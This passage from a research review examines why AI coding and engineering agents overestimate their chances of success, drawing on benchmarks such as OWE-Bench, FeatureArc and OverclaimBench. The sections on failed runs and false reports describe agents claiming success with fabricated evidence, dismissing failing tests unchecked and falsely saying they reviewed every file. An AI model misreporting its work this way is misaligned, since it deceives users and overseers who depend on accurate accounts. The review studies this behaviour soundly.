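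These models rarely approved bad code, so a more demanding prompt could hardly reduce such approvals. Models that review hardware designs also err mostly toward rejection. Farrag reports that in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of twelve current models, all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, while the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The study also found that tests with planted bugs can understate how often reviewers miss real ones. Even so, the results make it unlikely that models approve any finished code by default. However, the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, and a model that is strict in such verdicts may still give too high a probability of success when asked for a percentage.

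### Do models favor their own work?

The forecaster and the working agent used the same model, so the forecaster might have given the change a higher chance of success because it resembled what it would have written. Kaddour and colleagues checked this by having GPT and Gemini also judge each other's changes on 25 tasks. They did not include Claude.

| Forecaster | Average forecast for GPT's changes | Average forecast for Gemini's changes |
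|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

Both models rated GPT's changes higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. On average, they gave 73% to their own changes and 71% to each other's, which suggests little favoritism. GPT's changes also succeeded more often over the full 100 tasks.

The two models may also have preferred the style of GPT's code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75% of cases, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Haiku's in about 64%. When only one of two solutions included a written description of what the code did, Haiku picked that one 84% of the time. Models' favoritism toward their own work may be weak outside code too. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) gave models corrections that a program had confirmed to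 be improvements. In four model families, the study detected no difference between how the model that wrote the draft and a fresh model treated the corrections.

The forecasts were also far too high for the other model's changes, so favoritism can't explain most of the overconfidence. But the result doesn't show how an agent would judge a change during the session in which it wrote it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that models review their work better in a fresh session than by reviewing it repeatedly in the original one, although the language of the reviews also differed. If the same is true of forecasts, the agents that wrote the changes might have been even more overconfident than the separate forecasters.

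Using a separate forecaster also makes this a less direct test of the flawless-execution hypothesis, which is about agents neglecting their own errors. In the prompt excerpts they print, Kaddour and colleagues do not tell the forecaster which model does the work. A forecaster without this information cannot make full use of any information it has about its own error rate.

### When the tests are wrong

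Some of the failed changes may have been correct. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark. In one broken task, the description asks for a single space at the start of a line but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description exactly will fail.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. In 141 of these, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions did not mention. In one, the instructions told the agent to use a folder's name, which was "Sample.app", but the tests accepted only "Sample".

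Tests can also be too lenient. The most common problem in an audit of 100 tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, was that the tests barely checked the required behavior. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve checked attempts at 30 randomly chosen tasks and found that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If c is the share of changes that are really correct, the share that passes is then

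pass rate = 0.76 × c + 0.085 × (1 − c)

For GPT's pass rate of 35%, c is 39%. For Claude, c is 27%, and for Gemini it is 20%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out and the overconfidence hardly changes.

The overestimate remains even under a much more pessimistic assumption. If 30% of the tasks were broken and rejected every correct change, and forecasts were equally high for broken and sound tasks, GPT would have succeeded on 50% of the sound tasks, Claude on 39% and Gemini on 31%. The forecasts made after the run would still have been too high by 23, 22 and 46 points respectively.

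Part of the overconfidence could therefore come from requirements that nobody could have inferred, which would fit the explanation that agents misjudge what a task requires. Repeating the study on the repaired tasks would show how large that part is, but current models solve between 87% and 99% of them, so a model that forecast 95% for every task would look well calibrated. The 51 hardest tasks would be more informative, because success rates on them range from 53% to 98%.

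### Why the overconfidence outlasts the work

GPT's forecasts averaged 70% before the run and 73% after it, while Claude's averaged 64% before and 61% after. An assumption that future steps will go perfectly could have inflated only the earlier forecasts, because no steps remain once the change is finished. If it did, something else must have inflated the later forecasts by almost the same amount, which would be quite a coincidence.

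Gemini's average forecast did fall, from 99% to 77%. Most of its forecasts after the run were still close to 100%, so it must have given a minority of changes very low ones. But its AUROC was 0.51, which means it assigned the low forecasts almost at random, so finding the agent's mistakes does not explain why its overconfidence shrank.

A looser version of the hypothesis is still possible, in which the forecaster assumes that the working agent carried out each step correctly, just as it might for future steps. The forecaster could not run the code, so many slips would have been hard to notice. If it does assume this, closer inspection should lower forecasts mainly for changes that contain slips. The bug-finding prompt may have had this effect for Gemini and Claude, but it did not for GPT.

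Forecasters may also underestimate how many things have to be right at once. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models' confidence is reliable for a single requirement but not for a whole change, because one missed edge case makes the whole change fail. Suppose a change has to meet ten requirements, each with an independent 90% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all ten is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, so a forecaster that answers 90% because each part is probably right is 55 points too high. The arithmetic is the same as in the 50-step example, but it applies equally to forecasts made before and after the run.

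The forecasts before the run fit several explanations. Gemini's 99% looks like a default. The three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. GPT's 70% could be a less extreme default or an accurate estimate of how often GPT has a workable plan. If GPT had such a plan for 70% of the tasks and carried out half of those plans correctly, it would succeed 35% of the time, which is its actual success rate.

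A single attempt per task is enough to show that the models were overconfident. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on the related SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's success rate varied by only 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. But one attempt cannot show whether GPT failed because of slips. If GPT had a workable plan for 70% of the tasks and slipped half the time, then by the earlier formula for repeated runs, five attempts would produce at least one success on about 68% of the tasks. If it instead solved the same 35% each time and misunderstood the other tasks in the same way every time, the figure would stay at about 35%.

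## Long engineering projects: forecasts of scores on hidden tests

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models eight attempts at each of its 26 engineering tasks, which makes it possible to compare forecasts with the best of several tries. The company Mercor published the benchmark and recruited the experts who built the tasks. An agent may have to speed up a database engine, rebuild a machined part from drawings, design an electric aircraft or locate a sequence of earthquakes, and it has between 4 and 18 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model, read and wrote an average of 211 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run.

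### Scores and forecasts

Each task comes with visible cases on which the agent can test its work, such as practice programs or example parts. After the run, a separate program scores the finished work on hidden cases. No AI judge is involved, and there is no pass mark. The score depends on how far the agent improved on the solution it started with:

score = (r − b) / (c − b)

Here r is the number of points the work earned under the task's own rules, b is the number the starting solution earns, and c is a ceiling. The ceiling may be a known maximum, such as solving every chess puzzle, or an estimate of what is achievable. In the aircraft task, b is 0.227 and c is 1, so a design that earns 0.6 points scores 48%. Work that earns less than the starting solution scores 0%. Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% over all tasks.

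For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could also score the finished work on the visible cases with the same formula. After each run on these tasks, the model that had done the work read the instructions and the run's log, then forecast both scores in a single reply without using tools. For the hidden score it also gave an 80% interval, a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that the hidden cases differed from the visible ones and asked it for the main risk, which should have made its forecasts more cautious.

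All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by an average of 21 points. The overestimates ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The forecast intervals contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs. The score was below the interval in 44% of runs and above it in about 1%.

The agents had been just as optimistic while they worked. Cole and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read every log without seeing the hidden scores. It found that the agent had estimated its own score in 89% of runs. These estimates were 25 points too high on average.

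Some of the overestimate probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They rejected a task if a leading agent got, on average, two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the ceiling. Suppose an agent cannot tell two kinds of task apart and forecasts 60% for both, but scores 80% on one and 40% on the other. Its forecasts are right on average, but they would be 20 points too high on a benchmark that keeps only the harder kind. The logs should have helped the models recognize hard tasks, but not tasks on which only the hidden cases were hard. The same models might therefore be less overconfident about ordinary engineering work.

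### Forecasts above the best of eight attempts

If agents forecast as if they would execute flawlessly, their forecasts should be close to the best of many attempts. On the 21 tasks, the average attempt scored 25.8%, and the best of a model's eight attempts averaged 38.0%. The average forecast was about 47%, about nine points higher than the average best attempt.

Cole and colleagues report the overestimates of only two models, but the smallest for any model was 13 points, so every other model's forecasts were at least 13 points too high. The table shows how far each model's best attempts scored above its average.

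| Model | Average score | Best of eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 68.3% | 13.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 58.3% | 14.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | 58.4% | 16.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | 57.1% | 15.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0% | 52.7% | 13.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32.8% | 51.0% | 18.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1% | 45.6% | 16.5 points |
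| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.2% | 18.1 points |
| Kimi K3.1 | 13.6% | 20.6% | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | 23.4% | 11.0 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 6.8 points |
| Beam 1.0 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 5.6 points |
| Inkling | 1.1% | 3.8% | 2.7 points |

For the six weakest models, the difference is less than 13 points, so their average forecasts were probably higher than their best results. Argon's forecasts were 40 points too high, so they were probably also above its best result. For the other seven models, the forecasts may have been above or below the best attempt. The comparison is approximate because the table covers all 26 tasks and the forecasts cover only 21. It is also less informative about the weakest models, since a model that scores close to 0% can hardly forecast too low.

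Forecasts above the best of eight attempts count against the flawless-execution hypothesis but do not refute it. In a run with thousands of steps, all eight attempts may contain slips. If only 5% of attempts were free of serious slips, eight attempts would include a clean one just 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). If a model's scores on each task followed a bell curve, it would take roughly 80 attempts for the best one to reach the average forecast. An agent's forecast could conceivably describe such a rare run. But forecasts would probably also exceed all eight scores if every attempt had left out the same thing.

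### The gap between visible and hidden cases

About 12 of the 21 points of error come from the agents underestimating how much lower their work would score on the hidden cases than on the visible ones. On average, they expected a gap of 5.5 points, but the actual gap was 17.6. The other nine points come from overestimating the visible score itself.

Those nine points come mostly from seven of the 21 tasks. On the other 14, the average forecast of the visible score was within five points of the truth, so across those seven it must have been too high by roughly 15 points or more. In some tasks the agent could not calculate its visible score. In the aircraft task, for example, it had only a few practice flights and could not run the simulator that graded its design. Unnoticed slips may explain some of the nine points.

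They are less likely to explain the rest. On the 14 tasks where agents knew roughly how well they had done on the visible cases, they expected to score 7 points lower on the hidden tests but scored 20 points lower. Cole and colleagues picked out these tasks after seeing the results, but the estimates in the logs show a similar pattern. When agents knew their visible score, their hidden score was 20.4 points lower and they overestimated it by 18.5 points, so they had allowed for a drop of only about two points.

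How well agents anticipated the gap depended on the kind of visible cases they had.

| Visible cases | Number of tasks | Actual gap | Gap the agents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 points | About 2 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points | About 11 points |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 points | About 6 points |

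Agents' forecasts came closest when the visible cases included the answers, perhaps because the risk of fitting a solution to known answers is familiar. Before reading any forecasts, Cole and colleagues had predicted that agents would expect less than half of the gap where it was largest. Agents did expect less than half (27%) on the tasks whose cases differed by design, but they expected just over half (55%) on the tasks with answers.

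The two largest gaps were in tasks about new surroundings. In one, the agent had to find patterns in vibration recordings that reveal faults in machine bearings, and the hidden cases came from machines it had no data on. Full marks required 37.5% accuracy; guessing gives 12.5%, and the best known method reaches 36%. Every attempt by every model earned full marks on the visible machines, but the average score on the hidden machines was 33%.

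The other task was to fill in the parts of satellite images that clouds had covered. The hidden cases came from new regions, and the average score fell from about 94% to 24%. On these two tasks, agents expected the new cases to be harder but underestimated how much harder. They forecast gaps of 15 to 18 points and hidden scores of 75% to 82%.

The overall result holds without these two tasks. When they are excluded, the actual gap was 12.3 points, while the agents expected about 4. Their hidden scores were still about 18 points lower than they forecast.

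### Slips and untested conditions

A mistake that spoils the work on every case lowers the visible and hidden scores alike, but a mistake in code that only the hidden cases use can create a gap between them. Of the 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases. Some of these failures may have come from ordinary bugs in code the agent had never run, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to conditions the agent failed to consider.

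For the seven tasks where the visible score was the worst guide to the best attempt, the researchers describe what went wrong in all eight attempts by one model:

- GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. It built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core of the system, and measured speed only on those programs.
- Opus 5.5 had to build a data store that could take in a stream of changes. It never tested an unusually large first batch at full size, and its program rewrote the whole table at every update.
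- Opus also stopped about an hour early on a task that involved compressing a record of database changes. It believed that little was left to gain, but it had not tried larger, unfamiliar workloads.
- Argon added shortcuts to a database that worked only because of quirks in the practice data.
- In the satellite task, Opus kept a neural network even after the network had done worse on a new region.

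In five of the seven tasks, the agent's main failure was not testing its work on cases like the hidden ones. Sol's shortcuts worked as intended on the practice programs, so the mistake was in the plan. In the satellite example, by contrast, Opus had evidence of the problem and did not act on it. Each analysis covers only one model, so these cases do not show how common each failure is.

In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not carry over to new cases, but it still overestimated its score by as much as in the other runs. This suggests that an agent can name the right risk without lowering its forecast to match, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

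Further checks on the visible cases did not help either. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished solutions by Opus and Sol for two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory. A new run of the same model had one more hour to improve each solution. One version of the instructions only asked for an improvement, while the other told the agent to compare every change with the current solution on the visible cases and keep the original if nothing was better.

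With the second version, agents submitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs instead of 3%, so they followed the instruction. But the average hidden score differed by only 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the solution worse, the visible score had stayed the same or risen. The experiment measured scores, so it doesn't show whether more checking would have changed the forecasts.

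The tasks of rebuilding parts from drawings or scans show why such checks can mislead. Most of the agents' programs for these tasks compared the part they had built with the drawing or scan. Disabling these comparisons in Sol's programs lowered the hidden score by 26 points and the visible score by 47. The checks therefore improved the work, but more on the cases the agent already had.

Argon had the largest gap of any model, at 35 points. On the two tasks just described, it ranked first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. In one attempt, it scored perfectly on two example parts but got 0.14 and 0.00 on two similar hidden parts. Cole and colleagues speculate that rewarding models during training for passing visible tests may cause some models to fit those tests too closely, but they have not tested this.

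### Agents can recognize their better attempts

The forecasts were more useful for comparing attempts. Choosing at random among a model's eight attempts at a task gives an average hidden score of 25.8%, and choosing the attempt with the highest hidden score gives 38.0%. Choosing the attempt with the highest visible score raises the average to 32.2%, about half of the possible gain. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast achieves 41% of the possible gain, compared with 50% for the visible score on the same attempts.

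This is better evidence of discrimination than a high AUROC across many tasks, which can come from knowing which tasks are easy. Here all the attempts are by the same model on the same task. But the forecasters had read the logs, which often contained test results, and may just have repeated those results. They did slightly worse than the visible score alone.

Agents also chose well within a run. They could submit several versions of their work, but only the last one counted, and it scored less than two points below their best.

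Visible scores only imperfectly predict which of two solutions is better. When Opus and Sol each made two shorter attempts at five of the tasks, the attempt with the higher visible score was also better on the hidden cases 69% of the time. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports a similar figure, 72.2%, for solutions to machine-learning problems.

A forecast that assumes flawless execution could also rank attempts correctly if the plans differed in quality, but a fixed default could not, because it would be the same for every attempt. The models may still add a constant amount of optimism to an otherwise informative estimate. Subtracting 21 points from each forecast would then correct the average but leave large errors on tasks like the bearings and the satellite images.

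### Predicting a chip design before the simulator runs

The models in these experiments could test their work before they forecast its score. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked for predictions without such tests. It gave four agents 20 problems in computer architecture, such as deciding which data a processor should discard when its fast memory is full. In the hardest version of each problem, the agent had information about the programs the chip would run but no simulator. It had to produce a design, write a program to estimate the design's performance, and state the performance it expected, with a range. The researchers then measured the design in a simulator.

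| Agent | Designs with a prediction | Median error | Result within the stated range | Overestimated designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 of 20 | 93% | 15% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 20 | 81% | 22% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 of 20 | 96% | 0% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 of 20 | 99% | 12% | 100% |

These errors are much larger than those in the engineering tasks, and the results rarely fell within the stated ranges. The agents are older than most in the engineering benchmark, and each made only one attempt per problem, so the differences between them mean little. But all four overestimated most of the designs they gave usable predictions for.

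Few of the failures were invalid designs. Of 80 designs, 56 ran in the simulator and met all the limits on matters such as storage and chip area. Of these, 31 performed worse than the reference design that came with the problem, and in 19 cases the agent had predicted an improvement. Wang and colleagues give three examples, with predictions for both designs:

| Problem and measure | Agent's design: predicted | Agent's design: measured | Reference design: predicted | Reference design: measured |
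|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging data between chips, in cycles (lower is better) | 25,800 | 218,500 | 26,000 | 5,240 |
| Assigning a neural network's layers to a chip, energy times delay (lower is better) | 1.0 million | 2,300 million | 2.0 million | 337 million |
| Tuning a memory controller, in GB per second (higher is better) | 41.8 | 62.9 | 38.6 | 72.5 |

The predictions for the reference designs are the most informative because the agent did not make those designs, so ignoring its own mistakes would not affect its predictions for them. Yet it expected the reference design in the first problem to take five times as many cycles as it actually took, and it underestimated the cost of the reference design in the second by a factor of about 170.

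In the third problem, the agent underestimated the bandwidth of both designs and still picked the wrong one. Wang and colleagues trace the three errors to factors the agents left out or misjudged: the distance data had to travel between chips, the overhead of mapping each layer, and the behavior of the memory controller. The agent misunderstood the hardware in each example, but three selected examples cannot show how often this happens.

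The agents' estimating programs were also poor at ranking designs. Wang and colleagues compared the programs' rankings with the simulator's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The median was 0.20 for GPT-5.5, based on only nine problems, and 0.13 for Gemma, based on only seven. The other two agents did not produce enough usable material for the comparison. The agents in the engineering tasks, who had test results to use, ranked their attempts much more successfully.

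Agents that receive test results as they work can still overestimate their next score. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents stated a range for their code's score before each evaluation. Between 32% and 61% of scores fell within the stated range, depending on the setup. In most setups, the scores outside the range were mainly below it.

Results on both benchmarks suggest that much of the error comes from conditions the agents did not foresee or whose effect they underestimated. This fits the explanation that agents misjudge what a task requires better than the explanation that they ignore their own slips. An agent could carry out its plan for the bearing task flawlessly and still do badly on new machines. Researchers could test this directly by describing the hidden conditions to the forecaster, without revealing the cases, and measuring how much of the 12-point error in the expected gap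 disappears. If most of it remained, the agents would have known about the conditions and still failed to allow for them.

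## Whether agents notice their own errors

An agent can allow for its error rate only if it finds out about its errors. The agents in the engineering projects could check their work only on the visible cases, not the hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, tests whether agents find their own mistakes when nobody points them out.

### When an agent's own tests pass

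Each of the 73 tasks follows one feature of a real software project through 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and then support for files as input. The agent sees each stage's description only after finishing the previous stage, and it always builds on its own code. Hidden tests check every stage, but nobody tells the agent the results or repairs its code.

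The ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but the complete feature worked in only 28.5% of runs. They could write and run their own tests, and the last of these passed in 73.8% of stages. The table shows how often the new behavior then passed the hidden tests.

| Stages | Passed hidden tests, all stages | Passed hidden tests when the agent's own tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.4% | 52.7% |
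| After a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The agent's own tests are therefore almost useless for predicting success. A forecast based only on whether they passed would have an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, but an agent that took passing tests as proof of success would have been overconfident by 47 points.

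An agent can miss its own error when it misreads a requirement, because its code and its test can then be wrong in the same way. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks covered every requirement on the list, but only 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests.

The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent's code passed such thorough checks but failed the hidden tests, excluding stages that followed an earlier failure. In 34 stages, the instructions explicitly stated the first requirement the code failed to meet. In another 12, that requirement followed from the instructions, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the existing code. Unlike the tests in SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks, these tests required only what the agent could have known.

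Agents also rarely retest their earlier work. Errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34, so agents find it harder to detect errors than to fix them. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most features but overlooked earlier errors in 95.2% of cases, close to the average. Three AI models judged the runs to produce these figures, but one of the researchers independently reached the same judgment in 56 of 60 cases.

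Failing tests did not help much either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated its changes. In only 23 cases had it checked this by running the same test on the original code. Some of these dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests.

### How failed runs continue

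*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces errors step by step through 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, worked on tasks at a command line. For each failed run, the researchers marked three points:

- The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the failure. It need not be the first error.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
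- The first observable sign is the first evidence in the run that something has gone wrong.

The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first observable sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project.

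Lock-in describes what happened, so a better agent might still have recovered after that point. These agents did not, but most of them kept working:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 18% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 9 |
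| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Successful runs also contained mistakes. In 71% of them, the agent recovered from at least one error. Signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. (These last two figures presumably count only runs that contained a sign, since 92% is more than 74%.)

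This contrast suggests that whether an agent acts on a warning matters more than whether it gets one. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because in failed runs only responses before lock-in count, and half of these runs had at most one step between the decisive error and lock-in. A run in which the agent responds well is also more likely to end up among the successful ones.

Zhao and colleagues attribute only 8.8% of the decisive errors to agents failing to carry out a reasonable strategy. They attribute 30.7% to false assumptions about the task or the computer, and 24.0% to missing knowledge. Counting neglected requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and hasty actions as execution errors too would bring the total to only 36%. Most of these runs would therefore have failed even if the agent had carried out its plan perfectly.

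The errors were also hard for an outside reader to spot. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of runs and asked whether each had already passed lock-in. Given only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in, and this rose to 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements.

Models may have particular trouble with their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4's rate for this blind spot was 41.4%. Inserting a word such as "However" after the error made models more likely to correct it, so they were able to correct their own errors but did not always do so.

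### Feedback on crashes but not on results

Agents get much more feedback on some kinds of error than on others. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 run parts of a fictional company in Odoo, a program for managing sales, stock and staff. In one of the 20 scenarios, the agent had to fill two customers' orders for chairs within a budget while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%.

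Odoo returned an error message when an agent used a wrong field name or sent badly formatted data, but it accepted orders that broke company policy or cost more than necessary. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to buy only from American vendors. The database listed each vendor's country, but the agent's code searched the vendors' names for words such as "American" or "Northern" instead, and it ran without an error.

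The agent "almost always reported success", whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the agent getting feedback on whether its code worked but not on whether its decisions were good, and taking working code to mean that the task was done. They don't say exactly how often the agent reported success, and they did not test what would happen if the software also flagged bad decisions.

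Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined failed customer-service runs by eight models and counted how often the agent claimed success in its last message. The agent did so in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but in only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check whether the problem was solved. Feedback may explain the lower rate, but telecom tasks also differ in other ways, and Advani notes that the comparison does not establish the cause.

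The kind of tool also seems to matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics problems. It compared the model without a tool, with a tool, and with training to use the tool. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

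| Question set | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message. A search returns results whether or not they answer the question, so the model may assume it has the right answer because it found something.

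The experiment does not isolate the tool's effect, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. The model trained to use code was also still very overconfident. It was almost 90% confident in its wrong answers, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on the two AIME competitions was about 0.69. Error messages can reveal that a program is broken, but a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

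### False reports of work done

An agent whose tests pass or whose code runs without error messages may sincerely believe that its work is correct. Agents also misreport facts that are in their own records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, in which agents review sets of files for tasks such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payment service is ready for release. Each set is small enough for the models to take in at once.

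The researchers checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient count, agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. The agent falsely claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and did not mention the unread files in another 27.5%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

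Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

A false report of this kind differs from an overconfident forecast. It describes what the agent did and can be checked against the agent's own record, whereas a forecast concerns a result the agent cannot yet see. An agent could truthfully report that it opened every file and still be overconfident when it gives a 95% chance that it found every defect. Another could falsely claim to have opened every file but give a well-calibrated 30% chance. Smyth and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, so their results do not show how often the two errors occur together.

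The agent had access to the record of which files it had opened, so missing feedback can hardly explain these false reports. An agent that delegates part of the work may lack information about what the others skipped. But when the researchers told the GPT models to do all the work themselves, nearly all of their incomplete reviews still ended in misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that sound complete without checking the work behind them, though they did not test this. If so, the same training could also raise forecasts, especially those made after a run.

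The benchmark probably overstates how common the problem is in ordinary use, because its designers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce it. In real programming sessions, the rate depends on what counts as misreporting. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which counted only severe cases, found misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions.

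Reports and forecasts overlap in practice. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that changed the code that sets up a database and announced that the change "ensures tables exist". The agent had made the change, but the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Announcing that an untested fix works is much like forecasting success with 100% confidence. The researchers classified 339 claims where users had objected and the agent had conceded the point, and 69% of these claims overstated the success of the work.

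### How much missing feedback can explain

An agent that honestly counts every error it knows about could still give nearly the same forecast as one that assumes flawless execution. The agent in the earlier example has a workable plan 90% of the time and a 2% chance of a fatal error at each of 50 steps, so it succeeds 33% of the time. Suppose it could remember its past work and estimated its error rate from the fatal errors it had noticed, which were only 5% of the total. That is about how often the agents in FeatureArc noticed that an earlier stage had gone wrong. It would put its error rate at 0.1% per step and forecast

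0.9 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 86%

An agent that ignored its errors completely would forecast 90%, so the two would be very hard to tell apart. If the agent noticed half of its fatal errors, it would forecast 54%. The explanation therefore requires nearly all fatal errors to go unnoticed. That could be true, because agents see and repair many ordinary slips, such as crashes, so the errors that ruin a run are mostly the ones they failed to catch.

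But without feedback, an agent can miss a flaw in its plan as well as a mistake in carrying it out. The agent that chose vendors by name never learned that its method was wrong, so it had no reason to doubt its plan. Forecasts based on such experience would be too high even if the agent executed its plan flawlessly. This fits the results from the long engineering projects, where the average forecast was higher than what the best of eight attempts achieved on average.

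A lack of feedback during a run also can't explain a forecast made before it. The agents in these experiments usually start without any memory of earlier runs, so they can know their error rate only from training. If training rewards a model for success but never includes predicting success, the model may not learn how often it fails.

Agents also neglect feedback they do get, for example by dismissing failing tests without checking them. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment stayed overconfident even though they learned the results of the contracts they accepted.

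FeatureArc describes an easier setting in which the user tells the agent only whether each stage passed. Researchers could ask for a forecast before every stage, with and without that information, to measure how much missing feedback contributes to overly high forecasts. If it is the main cause, agents that learn of their failures should lower their forecasts to near their actual success rate.

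## How long agents expect their own work to take

Asking an agent how long a task will take is another way to find out whether it expects to make mistakes. Repairs and dead ends take time, so an agent that expects no mistakes should underestimate how long it will need. People often make this error, which is called the planning fallacy.

### Why people finish late

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguish an internal approach to forecasting, in which the forecaster works through the parts of the project at hand, from an external approach, in which the forecaster asks how long similar projects took. The internal approach tends to underestimate the time needed. A building opens on schedule only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial.

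Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final thesis. The students made three forecasts, and the course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates. The 33 who finished during the study took 55.5 days on average.

| What the students assumed | Average forecast | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
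| Nothing in particular (as accurate as possible) | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes as well as it possibly could | 27.4 days | 11% |
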